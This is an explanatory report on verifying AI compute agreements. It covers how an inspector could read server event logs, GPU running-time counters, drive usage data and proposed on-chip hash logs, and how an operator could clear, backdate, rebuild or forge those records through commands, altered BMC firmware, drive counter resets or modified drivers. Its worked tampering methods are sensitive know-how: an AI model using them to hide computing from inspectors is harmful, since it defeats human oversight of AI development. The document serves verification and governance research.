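HPE's Integrated Management Log resembles the SEL, and its Active Health System log adds detailed sensor and configuration data for HPE's support staff. An administrator can clear either log from the BMC. HPE designed the Active Health System log for its own software, so an inspector would probably need the company's help to read everything in it.

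These logs make a cover-up take more work but don't prevent it. Dell's seems the more useful of the two to an inspector, because few owners would have a routine reason to wipe a server they intended to keep using as before.

The SEL may also show that someone cleared or disabled another log. IPMI has an optional event for additions to an auxiliary log, and its details can indicate either action. An operator who cleared the SEL before the other log could leave this entry behind.

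Some equipment keeps two copies of its event logs. Fortinet's *System event log (SEL)* describes a multi-module firewall in which each module stores its own events and a central controller collects them all. A GPU server can also have more than one management controller, so an inspector should ask for the logs from each.

### Clearing the log

An administrator can clear the SEL from the host's operating system, from the setup menu that appears when the server starts, or over the network. On Supermicro servers running Linux, Fischer uses the command `ipmitool sel clear`, which takes a few seconds. The setup menu on those servers can also clear the log but can't save a copy first. Lenovo's *System event logs* shows a similar menu option.

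Clearing the logs of a whole hall takes little more effort than clearing one server's. FreeIPMI's *ipmi-sel*, the manual for another common tool, explains how to send one command to a range of servers. The tool handles 64 servers at a time by default, so the hall's 125 would need two rounds. It can also delete individual entries, if the BMC supports this. An operator could remove everything from day 23 to day 64 and leave the rest of the log looking normal. Gaps in the record numbers wouldn't prove the deletion, because IPMI doesn't require the numbers to be consecutive.

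NVIDIA's DGX firmware can limit which IPMI commands the host may use, or hide the BMC's IPMI interface from the host. This protects the log against an intruder who has taken over the operating system. It does much less against the operator, who has the BMC password and can change the setting.

An operator can also remove entries, or keep them out of the log, without appearing to clear it. BlueField's owner can lower the log's capacity, and the BMC then deletes the oldest entries to fit. Setting the capacity to ten and back to 300 would therefore remove almost every entry. Graphcore documents commands for changing a sensor's limits and for switching off its events. An operator who used them before a training run could keep temperature entries out of the log, although starting and stopping the server might still leave some entries.

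### What clearing leaves behind

Every IPMI-compliant BMC must be able to report when someone last cleared the log or deleted an entry. OpenBMC's *test ipmi sel.robot*, part of the test suite for a widely used open-source BMC firmware, checks this "most recent erase timestamp" against the BMC's current time. Some BMCs also start the new log with an entry recording that the old one was cleared.

The BMC reports only the latest erasure of its log. If the operator clears the log on day 65 to hide a training run and again on day 90 as ordinary maintenance, the inspector will see only the day 90 erasure.

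#### Changing the clock

The dates come from the BMC's clock, which an administrator can also set, so a more careful operator could backdate the erasure. On day 65, the operator would set the clock to ten days before the declared period, clear the log, and set the clock forward again. The erasure should then appear to have happened before day 1. The BMC dates ordinary entries itself, but the operator could move the clock again to add a false shutdown entry for day 1.

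IPMI defines a pair of log entries for a clock change, one just before it and one just after. However, the software that changes the clock is normally responsible for adding them, so an operator who writes their own script can leave them out. The drives' persistent event log is stronger here because the drive itself records the change.

Wrong dates can also have an innocent cause. ManualsLib's *Platform Management* describes an older board whose clock restarts from zero whenever the management controller resets, and stays wrong until the host next boots and sets it. According to FreeIPMI's manual, some BMCs store local time, as IPMI originally specified, while others don't. An entry that seems a few hours out may only reflect a difference in time zone.

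An inspector who copied the log on the first visit could detect the simple version of this trick. If the log held 140 entries then and they are gone on day 91, either newer entries have overwritten them or someone has cleared the log in between, whatever the erase timestamp shows. The operator could respond by rebuilding the old log with a script that sets the clock to each entry's original time and adds an entry with the same contents. The rebuilt entries could match the inspector's copy except perhaps in their record numbers, which the BMC assigns.

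Clearing the log doesn't reset the running-time counters. If the server was on for 980 hours, its drives' power-on hours should still include that time, and so should the BMC's own power-on counter if it has one. An operator who erases the log still has to account for those hours, without the entries that could help explain them.

### Does an empty log mean anything?

An empty log is poor evidence of cheating, because administrators have good reasons to clear one. On servers that stop logging when full, they have to clear the log to record new faults. Fischer's Supermicro server pauses during startup to report a full log. FreeIPMI has an option that displays all the entries and then clears them, for administrators who save their logs elsewhere. After one BlueField update restarted the record numbers from 1, NVIDIA advised customers to clear the whole SEL to avoid conflicts.

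An operator who cleared the logs for maintenance may have saved copies, and the inspector should ask for them. Honest operators could use these copies to support their account, but the copies prove little by themselves because a saved log is usually a text file that anyone can edit.

The timing of the erasures across the hall may be more revealing. If the 125 logs show erasures scattered over the past year, they probably reflect repairs to individual servers. If all the erasures fall within the same ten minutes on day 89, the operator ran a script shortly before the inspection. Fleet-wide maintenance would produce the same pattern, but there should also be work orders for it or a firmware update on the same day.

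Missing log entries can contradict the operator's account. If the operator says that the servers shut down on day 1 and started again on day 91 for the inspection, a BMC that logs shutdowns and boots should have entries for both. If the log has neither entry and its erase timestamp is from last year, the inspector would know that either the log or the account was wrong, provided that the log wasn't full and a test restart on the same server produced the usual entries.

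## If nobody has tampered, can the records show that AI training took place?

If every record in the hall is genuine and the inspector has readings from both visits, the inspector can tell fairly reliably whether the servers were on and can put an upper limit on how much computing the GPUs did. It is much harder to show that the GPUs were used to train a model, because training differs from other heavy work mainly in how activity rises and falls from moment to moment, and the persistent records contain almost none of that detail.

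### What live measurements can identify

Software can recognise AI training quite well while it is running. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with the ordinary readings NVIDIA GPUs provide. Their 1,404 runs covered AI training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering, and took about 117 GPU-hours on nine GPU models. Once a second they recorded nine signals: how busy the GPU and its memory were, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the host. This produced 445,310 sets of readings.

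They then used labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts new readings into categories. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and was almost as accurate with only five seconds of readings at a time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training samples. At that rate, it would flag about 30 GPUs at any moment in a hall of 1,000 running only inference. It detected training only 43–87% of the time on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds missing from its examples.

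An inspector can get similar results without relying on the GPU's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a later Hopper GPU than the H100, and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier detected at least 99% of training under three of them and 48–88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%.

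Gargiulo and Kulp found that the most recognisable part of training is the update to the model's parameters at the end of each step. This update, which doesn't happen in inference, depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the GPU's power draw dips briefly.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested software that had been given examples of only the declared work, in this case inference and idling. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training, but it also almost constantly flagged undeclared work unrelated to AI. It flagged every sample from a program that did all the calculations of training but discarded every update, so no model improved. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

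All of these experiments were small. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and the others used a single GPU. Kimpson's software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a hall of 1,000 GPUs would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour.

### What a total leaves out

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier first determines whether the GPU is doing AI work, partly from absolute levels such as power draw and memory in use. It then separates training from inference using patterns, such as how regularly the power rises and falls, rather than absolute levels. The 30 measures that Gargiulo and Kulp used don't depend on the absolute size of the current either. A lifetime total records only an amount, not how it varied over time.

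Suppose a GPU in training draws 700 watts for 0.7 seconds while it computes, then 500 watts for 0.3 seconds while it exchanges results with other GPUs, and repeats this cycle for 90 days. Another GPU draws a steady 640 watts over the same period. Both use about 1,380 kilowatt-hours, so their energy totals can't distinguish them, though a current probe could do so within seconds.

Averaging power readings over even a short time can erase the pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of a whole data centre and looked for a cycle that repeats about once a second. With a fast enough meter, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It still detected 94% when each reading was averaged over half a second, but only 32% when each was averaged over a full second. Rahman and Tajdari's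 method works with one reading a second, probably because it uses nine signals from each GPU instead of one for the whole building. Over 90 days, those nine signals would produce about 70 million numbers per GPU, while Time Run, the GPU's count of seconds with its driver loaded, would provide only one, its total increase.

An inspector couldn't prove that a program was training from the amount of arithmetic it did for each byte it moved to or from memory alone. This figure is fairly high in training, but Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training set-ups (35.3%) also fell within the training range. They chose these set-ups as difficult cases, so the overlap in an ordinary data centre could be smaller.

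Energy use is another possible sign of training. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the finished model on it, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can't avoid this extra computation. But the inspector would have to know how much text the GPUs processed, because inference on three trillion tokens would use roughly as much energy as training on one trillion.

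An energy total doesn't even reveal how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the total energy E as

E = rC + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is the overhead. The inspector sees only E. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. A GPU that used 500 kilowatt-hours while computing could therefore have done anything from 9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. The low-energy extreme comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless for training, but the energy per operation varied by a factor of two even within one 16-bit format.

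The researchers also calculated how much hidden computing an inspector with a perfect power meter might be unable to rule out alongside declared work. The theoretical upper limit was 1.16 times everything the GPU could have done in the declared 16-bit format. This worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity. The GPU is then free for the other 58% of the time, and 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast, so it could do hidden 8-bit work equal to 1.16 times its 16-bit capacity. The inspector therefore can't use the energy reading to rule out any hidden work that would fit on the machine. A schedule that the researchers constructed hid at least 0.41 times the 16-bit capacity. If the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the upper limit fell to 0.059 times.

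#### Two histories with the same records

Either of the uses below would have left the same totals for the hall of 1,000 GPUs over the 90 days. The training column uses the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes.

| | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| What the hall did | Trained a model | Answered customers' requests with a finished model |
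| Increase in Time Run | 7,776,000 seconds | 7,776,000 seconds |
| Data written to each drive | 3.9 TB of checkpoints | 3.9 TB of cached conversations and logs |
| System event log | Start on day 1, shutdown on day 90 | Start on day 1, shutdown on day 90 |

The inference service could write as much data as training checkpoints would by writing only 43 GB a day to each drive, which is quite plausible. There would be too few new memory errors to help distinguish training from inference.

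An inspector might still tell these histories apart if the drives keep dated snapshots of their totals. Hourly snapshots in the training hall would show every drive gaining the same 1.8 GB or so each hour, day and night, while writes from the inference service would probably rise and fall with the number of customers. The snapshots restore some of the pattern over time that the totals lose, and they may be the best hint of training in the ordinary records.

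Regular writes of the same size would still be only a hint, because a scheduled backup can also write the same amount every hour. Similarly, the method in the data centre study by Kimpson and colleagues detects a regular cycle in the power draw, but they warn that a non-AI program or a batch of inference jobs could also produce one.

### Records designed for inspectors

Manufacturers could instead design GPUs to keep a record for this purpose. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes firmware that would interrupt the GPU's work at random times and compute a hash of the model weights (parameters) in the GPU's memory. A hash is a short number calculated from data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same result. The firmware would store the hash in non-volatile memory, where an inspector could read it months later.

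For each hash, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and a "training transcript" with the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that led to them. The inspector would then re-run a few short segments to check that training leads from one checkpoint to the next. To protect trade secrets, the inspector would do this on separate computers that both sides trust. If the transcript is genuine, the inspector can learn whether the run happened, how large it was and what data it used.

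Such a log would need very little space, since one 32-byte hash every ten days comes to about 1.2 kilobytes a year. The maintenance counters are uninformative about training because of what their designers chose to record, not because a small memory chip lacks room for more useful records.

#### How many GPUs to inspect

Shavit's scheme doesn't require the inspector to read every GPU. Suppose that 10% of the GPUs carry a hash from a forbidden run. Each randomly chosen GPU then has a 90% chance of carrying no evidence, and the chance that 44 of them all carry none is

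0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097

or about 1%. This is true of a hall with 1,000 GPUs and of one with 100,000, since the calculation depends on the share that carry evidence. If the share were only 1%, the inspector would need 459 GPUs for the same confidence. The 44 should also come from different servers, because GPUs in the same server have probably worked on the same jobs.

A GPU could take part in a forbidden run without saving a hash during it. If a GPU saves f hashes a day on average, at random times, the probability that it saves at least one in T days is 1 − e^(−fT). At an average of one hash every ten days, that probability is about 95% for a 30-day run, so roughly 105 of the hall's 1,000 GPUs would have to take part for 100 to hold evidence.

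Large runs are easier to catch because they need more GPUs or more time. Shavit estimates that inspectors would need about 132 GPU inspections a year at an operator with 1,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. For a run about 17 times as large, seven inspections a year would be enough.

The inspector can use the same sampling to check whether Time Run increased during a declared shutdown. If 44 randomly chosen GPUs show no increase, and the readings are genuine, the inspector can be about 99% confident that fewer than 10% of the GPUs ran. Those GPUs could still have done up to 216,000 GPU-hours of hidden work. An increase would also be weaker evidence of training than an incriminating hash.

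#### Obstacles

Shavit leaves some difficult problems open. Researchers have already defeated early methods of checking training transcripts, and the firmware can't easily distinguish a neural network from a climate model, so some GPUs would have to be exempt from logging. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of logging weights on the chip as medium and estimated that it was one to five years away.

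Other proposals would record less about the model itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much computing a workload used and which other chips they were connected to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests separate devices that log the chips' network traffic and power draw, so that inspectors can compare the logs with what the declared work should have produced. These logs would start only when someone installed the equipment, whereas many servers already have the maintenance records.

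### Reading the 90-day records together

Suppose the operator declared that the hall was switched off for all 90 days, and the inspector finds the following changes since the first visit:

- The event logs show that the servers started on day 23 and shut down on day 64.
- Each drive gained 980 power-on hours.
- Time Run went up by 960 hours on every GPU.
- Each drive received about 1.8 TB of new data.
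- Six GPUs have new uncorrectable memory errors.

The hall was clearly powered on, since three kinds of device recorded about the same running time, and the log shows when they were running. The GPUs could have done up to 960,000 GPU-hours of work. We would expect between three and eleven uncorrectable errors from that much work, based on the error rates of Meta's and Delta's H100s, so the six recorded errors are consistent with heavy use.

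The 1.8 TB written to each drive makes it unlikely that the servers stood idle. It is also about what a training run for a 70-billion-parameter model would write in 40 days if it saved a checkpoint every half hour. But the operator could admit to breaking the shutdown and say that the hall was serving customers, and these readings would not disprove that claim. To check it, the inspector would have to ask for customer records, software logs or the stored data.

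The next table gives other combinations the inspector might find. It assumes genuine readings from the same GPUs and drives on both visits.

| Change between visits | Was the hall on? | Were the GPUs busy? | Did they train a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in power-on hours, Time Run or data written, and no log entries | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Power-on hours up by 2,100, Time Run by a few minutes | Yes | Hardly at all | No significant training |
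| Power-on hours up by 2,100, Time Run by 50 hours | Yes | For at most 50 hours each | Possible, within a limit of 50,000 GPU-hours |
| Both up by about 2,100 hours, with little data written | Yes | Unknown | Unknown, since the hall may have stood idle or stored its checkpoints elsewhere |
| Both up by about 2,100 hours, with 3.9 TB written to each drive | Yes | Probably | Possible, but inference or copying data could explain it |
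| Both up by about 2,100 hours, with thousands of terabytes written to each drive | Yes | Very probably | Inference is the likelier cause of the writing, but the hall may have trained a model as well |
| Time Run up by 960 hours, power-on hours unchanged | Yes | For at most 960 hours each | Possible, and the inspector should ask which drives the servers used |

#### Why an increase is stronger evidence than no change

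A large increase in recorded running time during a declared shutdown contradicts the declaration. Small increases can have other causes. Starting the servers to read the counters adds a few minutes, and a technician might have tested a server for an hour, but neither would explain an increase of 960 hours on 1,000 GPUs.

An unchanged figure is much weaker support for the declaration. The operator may have stored everything outside the hall, memory errors are rare, and the event log may have been full. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator secretly trained a model in the hall, and that half the operators who did so would leave the drives' write totals unchanged. Finding no change then lowers the probability only to about 5%.

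Time Run is better in this respect, since a genuine count should go up whenever a GPU works with its driver loaded. But a dishonest operator would want the inspector to see an unchanged count, and would have no reason to forge an incriminating increase. The inspector can therefore trust a large increase more readily than a lack of change.

#### Is there any trace of forbidden computing?

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that inspectors at an AI data centre would find "no physical traces distinguishing between permitted and prohibited computations". Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations. Shavit similarly argues that a useful model and a dangerous one need the same training hardware and may differ only in their code and data.

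This view is largely right for rules about what the GPUs compute. An agreement might permit inference but forbid training, or permit one model and forbid another, and the maintenance records would be little help in enforcing either rule. They are more useful for rules about whether the GPUs run, or for how long, because the kind of computing then doesn't matter.

The records can also help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, because Time Run puts an upper bound on the number of operations the GPUs could have done. Shavit assumes that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If each of the hall's 1,000 GPUs ran for 50 hours, together they did at most 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or twice that with 8-bit arithmetic. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Since GPUs work well below their maximum speed in real training, the inspector could be fairly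 confident that nobody had used the hall to train a model on that scale.

One hall's records are not enough to check much larger limits. A US executive order that was in force until January 2025 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At the 16-bit rate, this hall could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so reaching that threshold in the same period would take about 13 such halls running at full speed throughout. An inspector checking a limit of that size would have to add up Time Run across every hall that might have shared the work.

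## What can an operator who controls the firmware rewrite?

An inspector who uses Time Run to calculate how much computing a hall could have done has to trust that the recorded time is genuine. Ordinary administrator commands can clear a BMC's event log, but no documented command lowers a GPU's Time Run or an NVMe drive's lifetime totals. To change these records, an operator would need a manufacturer's service tools, altered firmware or direct access to the memory chip that stores them.

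There seems to be no public case of an operator rewriting device records to hide computing, but people have done it for money. A used hard drive sells for more if it looks new, and in 2025 buyers discovered that someone had reset the counters on large numbers of them.

### The used-drive fraud

Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* describes the first case. In early January 2025, a reader of the German technology site bought two 14 TB Seagate Exos server drives that the retailer described as new. The casings had slight damage, but the SMART figures looked normal and the drives passed their self-tests. A few days later the reader checked them again with a smartmontools option that also displays Seagate's FARM log. According to that log, one drive had already run for 10,000 hours and the other for 15,000. The reader complained and ordered replacements from a second retailer,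 but those had already run for 22,000 hours.

Seagate told Heise that it is possible to reset a drive's SMART values and that the FARM hours were probably correct.

FARM stands for Field Accessible Reliability Metrics. In *Introduction to HDD Field Accessible Reliability Metrics*, Burnett and Shumway (2021) explain that Seagate, their employer, created it to help owners of large fleets of drives predict failures. The FARM log contains about 170 figures on drives that connect by SATA and about 140 on those that connect by SAS, far more than SMART provides. The figures cover workload, errors, environment and reliability, including separate totals for each read/write head. Any customer can read the log with free software.

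In 2021 Seagate's SSDs didn't have FARM, so the log would help an inspector mainly with hard drives in a storage system, not with the SSDs inside GPU servers.

By the time of Heise's *Hard disk fraud*, almost 200 readers had found long running times on supposedly new Seagate drives, with an average of around 25,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous use. NASCompares' *Used Seagate EXOS HDDs Missold as 'New'* (2025) gives a range of 15,000 to 50,000 hours and mentions buyers in Japan and Australia as well as Europe. The online retailer Galaxus told its customers that it had also sold some of the drives.

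Heise suspected that many of the used drives sold as new came from people in China who had used them for the cryptocurrency Chia and given up when it stopped being profitable. Storage on the Chia network had fallen from about 34 exabytes in summer 2024 to about 19, a drop equivalent to roughly a million 16 TB drives. Nobody knows how many of those drives fraudsters sold as new. In a February 2025 statement that NASCompares reprinted, Seagate said it had not supplied the drives to the retailers and that someone in the used market had probably relabelled them.

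#### How the fraud changed

At first the fraudsters reset the SMART values but did not change FARM. Then readers sent Heise examples from Ironwolf, Seagate's series for network storage, that passed more of the usual checks. Heise's *Ironwolf also affected* reports that these drives had recent production dates on their labels and serial numbers from newer drives. A search on Seagate's website therefore showed a warranty until 2029. FARM still contained the real running time and production date. Physical clues included dents in the casing and stickers placed too low.

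The false serial numbers would be a problem for an inspector relying on them to detect swapped drives. The fraudsters seem to have changed the number both on the label and inside the drive. An operator who could do that wouldn't have to alter any usage counter. They could replace the drive that did the work with a spare that had suitable totals, and give the spare the original drive's serial number.

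The fraudsters then altered FARM too. Heise's *Even more sophisticated* describes 20 TB Exos drives with false running times in both FARM and SMART, so comparing the two no longer exposed the fraud. Seagate explained that FARM collects its data from several internal logs and that "depending on knowledge and capabilities, logs can be cleared". FARM is therefore more detailed than SMART but isn't an independent record, because it still relies on what the drive has stored about itself.

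The remaining clue was the operating time of the individual heads, which the fraudsters had not changed. Heise prints a sample reading from a drive with 2,863 power-on hours and no more than 19 hours on any head, so the head figure must measure something narrower than time switched on, probably time spent writing. That would give an inspector another sign of how much work a drive had done. But there is no obvious reason why somebody who can clear one internal log couldn't learn to clear this one.

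#### The workshop in Malaysia

In May 2025 Malaysian officials and members of Seagate's security team raided a storage room outside Kuala Lumpur. Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* reports that they seized almost 700 Seagate drives of up to 18 TB. Six men, apparently on low hourly pay, reset the drives' SMART values, then cleaned, relabelled and repackaged the drives and sold them through two large online marketplaces. According to Seagate, the workshop took in thousands of US dollars a month.

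Suspiciously low prices, rather than the counters, exposed the workshop. A sales manager noticed them and alerted Seagate, which bought a drive and confirmed that it was a fake.

The investigators also found Toshiba and Western Digital drives, and the resetting equipment had just erased some of the Western Digital ones. Heise points out that fraud is harder to prove with these makes because they have no equivalent of FARM. Heise also calls the FARM data "non-erasable", which is hard to reconcile with the altered drives it had reported earlier and with Seagate's own statement.

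The trade continued after the raid. Heise's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks* describes a later buyer whose Exos drives had run for almost 20,000 hours. The retailer, Proshop, traced them to a batch of ten from an unofficial distributor. Heise's *No end in sight* reports that in 2026 the data recovery company Attingo opened external USB drives it had bought as new. One contained a Western Digital drive from 2021 and another a Samsung drive from 2009. Both still held traces of old data under the new formatting. An operator who resets a drive's counters could also fail to erase the old data fully, leaving parts of a checkpoint on the drive.

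#### What the fraud shows about cost and skill

Resetting a hard drive's counters must be cheap once somebody has the equipment, because the workshop could pay six people to do it, sell the drives at unusually low prices and still make money. Its stock of Seagate drives was not much smaller than the hall's 1,000 drives. Working out how to reset the counters presumably took much more skill than operating the equipment, but an operator could hire someone who already knew how.

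The operator's task would be harder than the fraudsters' in one respect. A fraudster wants a drive to look unused, so almost every counter should read zero. The operator would have to return the hours to about 6,900, the inspector's first reading, and make the data totals, command counts and busy time agree with that figure. Heise's reports don't show that the fraudsters could write any value they chose to the usage counters, although the serial numbers suggest they could do so for at least one field.

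The known cases include only the resets that someone detected. Buyers noticed the used Seagate drives because they could compare the SMART data with the FARM data. A Toshiba drive with reset counters might have looked normal, so the large number of Seagate cases doesn't mean that Seagate's counters are easier to change.

A government could do more than a workshop. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that an espionage group it called the Equation Group had software that could replace the firmware on drives from about a dozen brands. An operator that installed its own firmware on a drive could stop the counters during a training run, so it would not have to alter them afterwards.

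There is much less public evidence about data centre SSDs, which matter most in a GPU server, than about hard drives. SSDs have different firmware, and the equipment found in Malaysia might not work on them.

### Altered firmware in the BMC

Security researchers have studied BMC firmware closely because an intruder who controls it can control the whole server. Most of their work concerns outsiders breaking in, whereas an operator already has the BMC's password. Some flaws that alarm security teams would therefore add little to what an operator can do, though others would add a lot.

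#### The HPE implant

In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported that attackers had hidden malicious code in the firmware of iLO, HPE's version of the BMC. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* says the company had investigated such incidents since 2020. The code, which Amnpardaz named iLOBleed, remained after the owner reinstalled the server's operating system, and the attackers used it to wipe the disks repeatedly.

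iLOBleed also blocked firmware updates while displaying false results. An administrator who tried to install a new version would see the update apparently succeed and the new version number appear, but the altered firmware was still there. What gave it away was the design of the login page. As Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* explains, infected servers displayed version 2.55 on a page that still had the look of version 2.30.

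This case is the closest public example of what an inspector would have to worry about. The BMC showed its owner false information about itself, and the forgers were caught only because they hadn't copied the new page design. An attacker with the same access can also modify or wipe HPE's Integrated Management Log, according to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*. There doesn't seem to be a public case of anyone using this access to invent a history of when a server was on.

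In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a discussion on HPE's customer forum, one customer posted a reply from HPE's support staff, who said that the company had patched the flaw in 2017 and that the newer iLO 5 was not affected. Someone from Amnpardaz disagreed, writing that attackers could put an older, vulnerable version back on a patched server, alter it, and then make the server appear up to date. HPE's tenth-generation servers had a setting to prevent such downgrades, but it was off by default. The Amnpardaz poster also wrote that there was no trusted way to check a server's firmware directly. Amnpardaz released a scanning tool later that month.

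Many owners had never installed the patch anyway. On January 1, 2022, more than four years after the fix, a Dutch group of volunteer researchers searched the internet for vulnerable iLO systems and found 8,315 (Janssen, 2022, *Report DIVD-2021-00039*). After the group notified the owners, the number fell to 281 by mid-February, though some owners may have disconnected their systems from the internet instead of patching them.

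An operator who wanted to falsify records would have no reason to install the patch, and could reinstall the old version wherever the server allowed it. An inspector therefore can't rely on a manufacturer's fix to stop the owner from tampering, though it does protect the owner from intruders.

#### The AMI flaw

Many server makers use BMC software from AMI. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take full control of some AMI-based BMCs without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists changes to the BMC's own firmware as a possible consequence. The affected machines include the HPE Cray XD670, a server for eight H100s (The Hacker News, 2025).

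AMI released a fix on March 11, and HPE and Lenovo passed it on to their customers, but installing it meant taking servers out of service. On June 25, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, making it the first BMC flaw on the list.

This flaw gives an outsider roughly the access that the operator already has. It matters to an inspection mainly because an operator whose BMC logs turn out to be false can blame intruders. CISA's listing makes that explanation more believable, but the inspector would still want to know why intruders would hide six weeks of computing.

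#### The Supermicro flaws

The flaws in Supermicro's firmware would be more useful to a dishonest operator, because they defeat the check meant to stop an administrator from installing firmware that Supermicro hasn't signed. Supermicro rated two of the flaws as requiring a high level of privilege, which is a serious obstacle for an outside attacker, but the operator already has that privilege.

Supermicro needed three attempts to solve the problem. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, tells the story from the side of Binarly, the security company that found most of the flaws:

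- In January 2025 a first flaw in the signature check became public, along with a fix.
- Binarly found a way around the fix and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro disclosed both in September 2025 and released new fixes.
- Binarly got around those as well, and Supermicro released a third set in January 2026.

SecurityWeek reported that one of the two September flaws could also bypass Supermicro's Root of Trust, a hardware feature meant to guarantee that the BMC runs genuine firmware. Supermicro said it knew of no attacks using either flaw.

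Ivanov examined the January 2026 firmware for two boards and concluded that it fixes the problem and prevents a return to older versions. His reservations were that Supermicro hadn't replaced its signing keys, and that on one of the boards part of the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where someone with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass it.

For about a year, an operator with affected servers could therefore have installed altered BMC firmware even after applying every available update. This is still possible on servers that have the older versions.

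#### What altered BMC firmware could change

The BMC's firmware writes the event log, dates new entries, records when the log was last erased and, on boards that have one, maintains the power-on counter. Somebody who rewrote the firmware could in principle change all of these together. For example, the altered firmware could leave out every start and shutdown between day 23 and day 64. The erasure time would still show last year's date because nothing had been erased. An inspector would find that the log agreed with the power-on counter, but the same altered firmware would have produced both.

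Signature checks don't stop an operator from altering firmware that it signs itself. Some of the largest data centre companies build their own BMC firmware; Meta, for instance, maintains its own version of OpenBMC. A company that does this can change how its BMCs keep records without exploiting any flaw, and the modified firmware will pass the signature check.

### GPUs

#### Signed firmware and unsigned data

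NVIDIA protects its GPU firmware better than most server makers have protected their BMCs. Since the second generation of its Maxwell GPUs, in 2014, its chips have run certain firmware only if NVIDIA has cryptographically signed it. So the volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver, have had to wait for NVIDIA to release signed files before they could fully support newer GPUs. The firmware that manages start-up and power on recent generations also has to be signed. To stop that firmware from counting seconds, an operator would need NVIDIA's private key or a flaw in how the chip checks signatures, and no such flaw seems to be public for the H100.

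But a signature protects code, which stays the same until the next update. The InfoROM's data change while the GPU is in use, so NVIDIA can't sign the final contents at the factory. The GPU could protect the data by adding an authentication tag, calculated from the data and a secret key that never leaves the chip. NVIDIA may do this on some products, but the only protection it describes publicly is the checksum, which is easy to recalculate.

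*GPUThor* rewrote an Ampere GPU's InfoROM with nvflash without needing to alter the signed firmware, so a check of the firmware alone would not have detected the change. Because nvflash runs on the host, an operator might be able to use it on every GPU in a data hall without opening a server.

This falls short of forging Time Run, because the researchers did not try to set a running total to a chosen value. NVIDIA may also have added protection on Hopper and later generations. A laboratory with a spare H100 could test whether nvflash can change the card's Time Run, and the result would be very useful to anyone drafting an agreement.

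#### An altered driver

The driver on the host is much easier to change than the GPU's firmware. Since 2022, NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel, and anyone can edit and compile it. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed which component keeps the Time Run total, so it's unclear how much an operator would gain by changing the driver.

| How the GPU keeps Time Run | What an altered driver could do |
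|---|---|
| The host driver counts the seconds and saves the total | Stop the count, or save a false total |
| The GPU's firmware counts, but only when the driver instructs it to | Leave out the instruction, so that the total doesn't rise |
| The GPU's firmware counts and saves without help | Display a false total, while the true one stays in the InfoROM |

In the last case, an inspector who moved the board to a trusted computer would see the real figure. Moving it wouldn't help in the first two, because the GPU would never have recorded the hours. The operator could reinstall the official driver before the inspection, and the board might show nothing unusual.

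A driver can undo protection that signed firmware is supposed to provide, as happened with an earlier NVIDIA restriction. In 2021 NVIDIA limited how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine cryptocurrency. It said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. A few weeks later it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Users could install this driver without breaking a signature because it was NVIDIA's own. If any official driver, past or future, failed to update Time Run correctly, an operator could likewise install it without breaking a signature.

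#### What repair businesses can do

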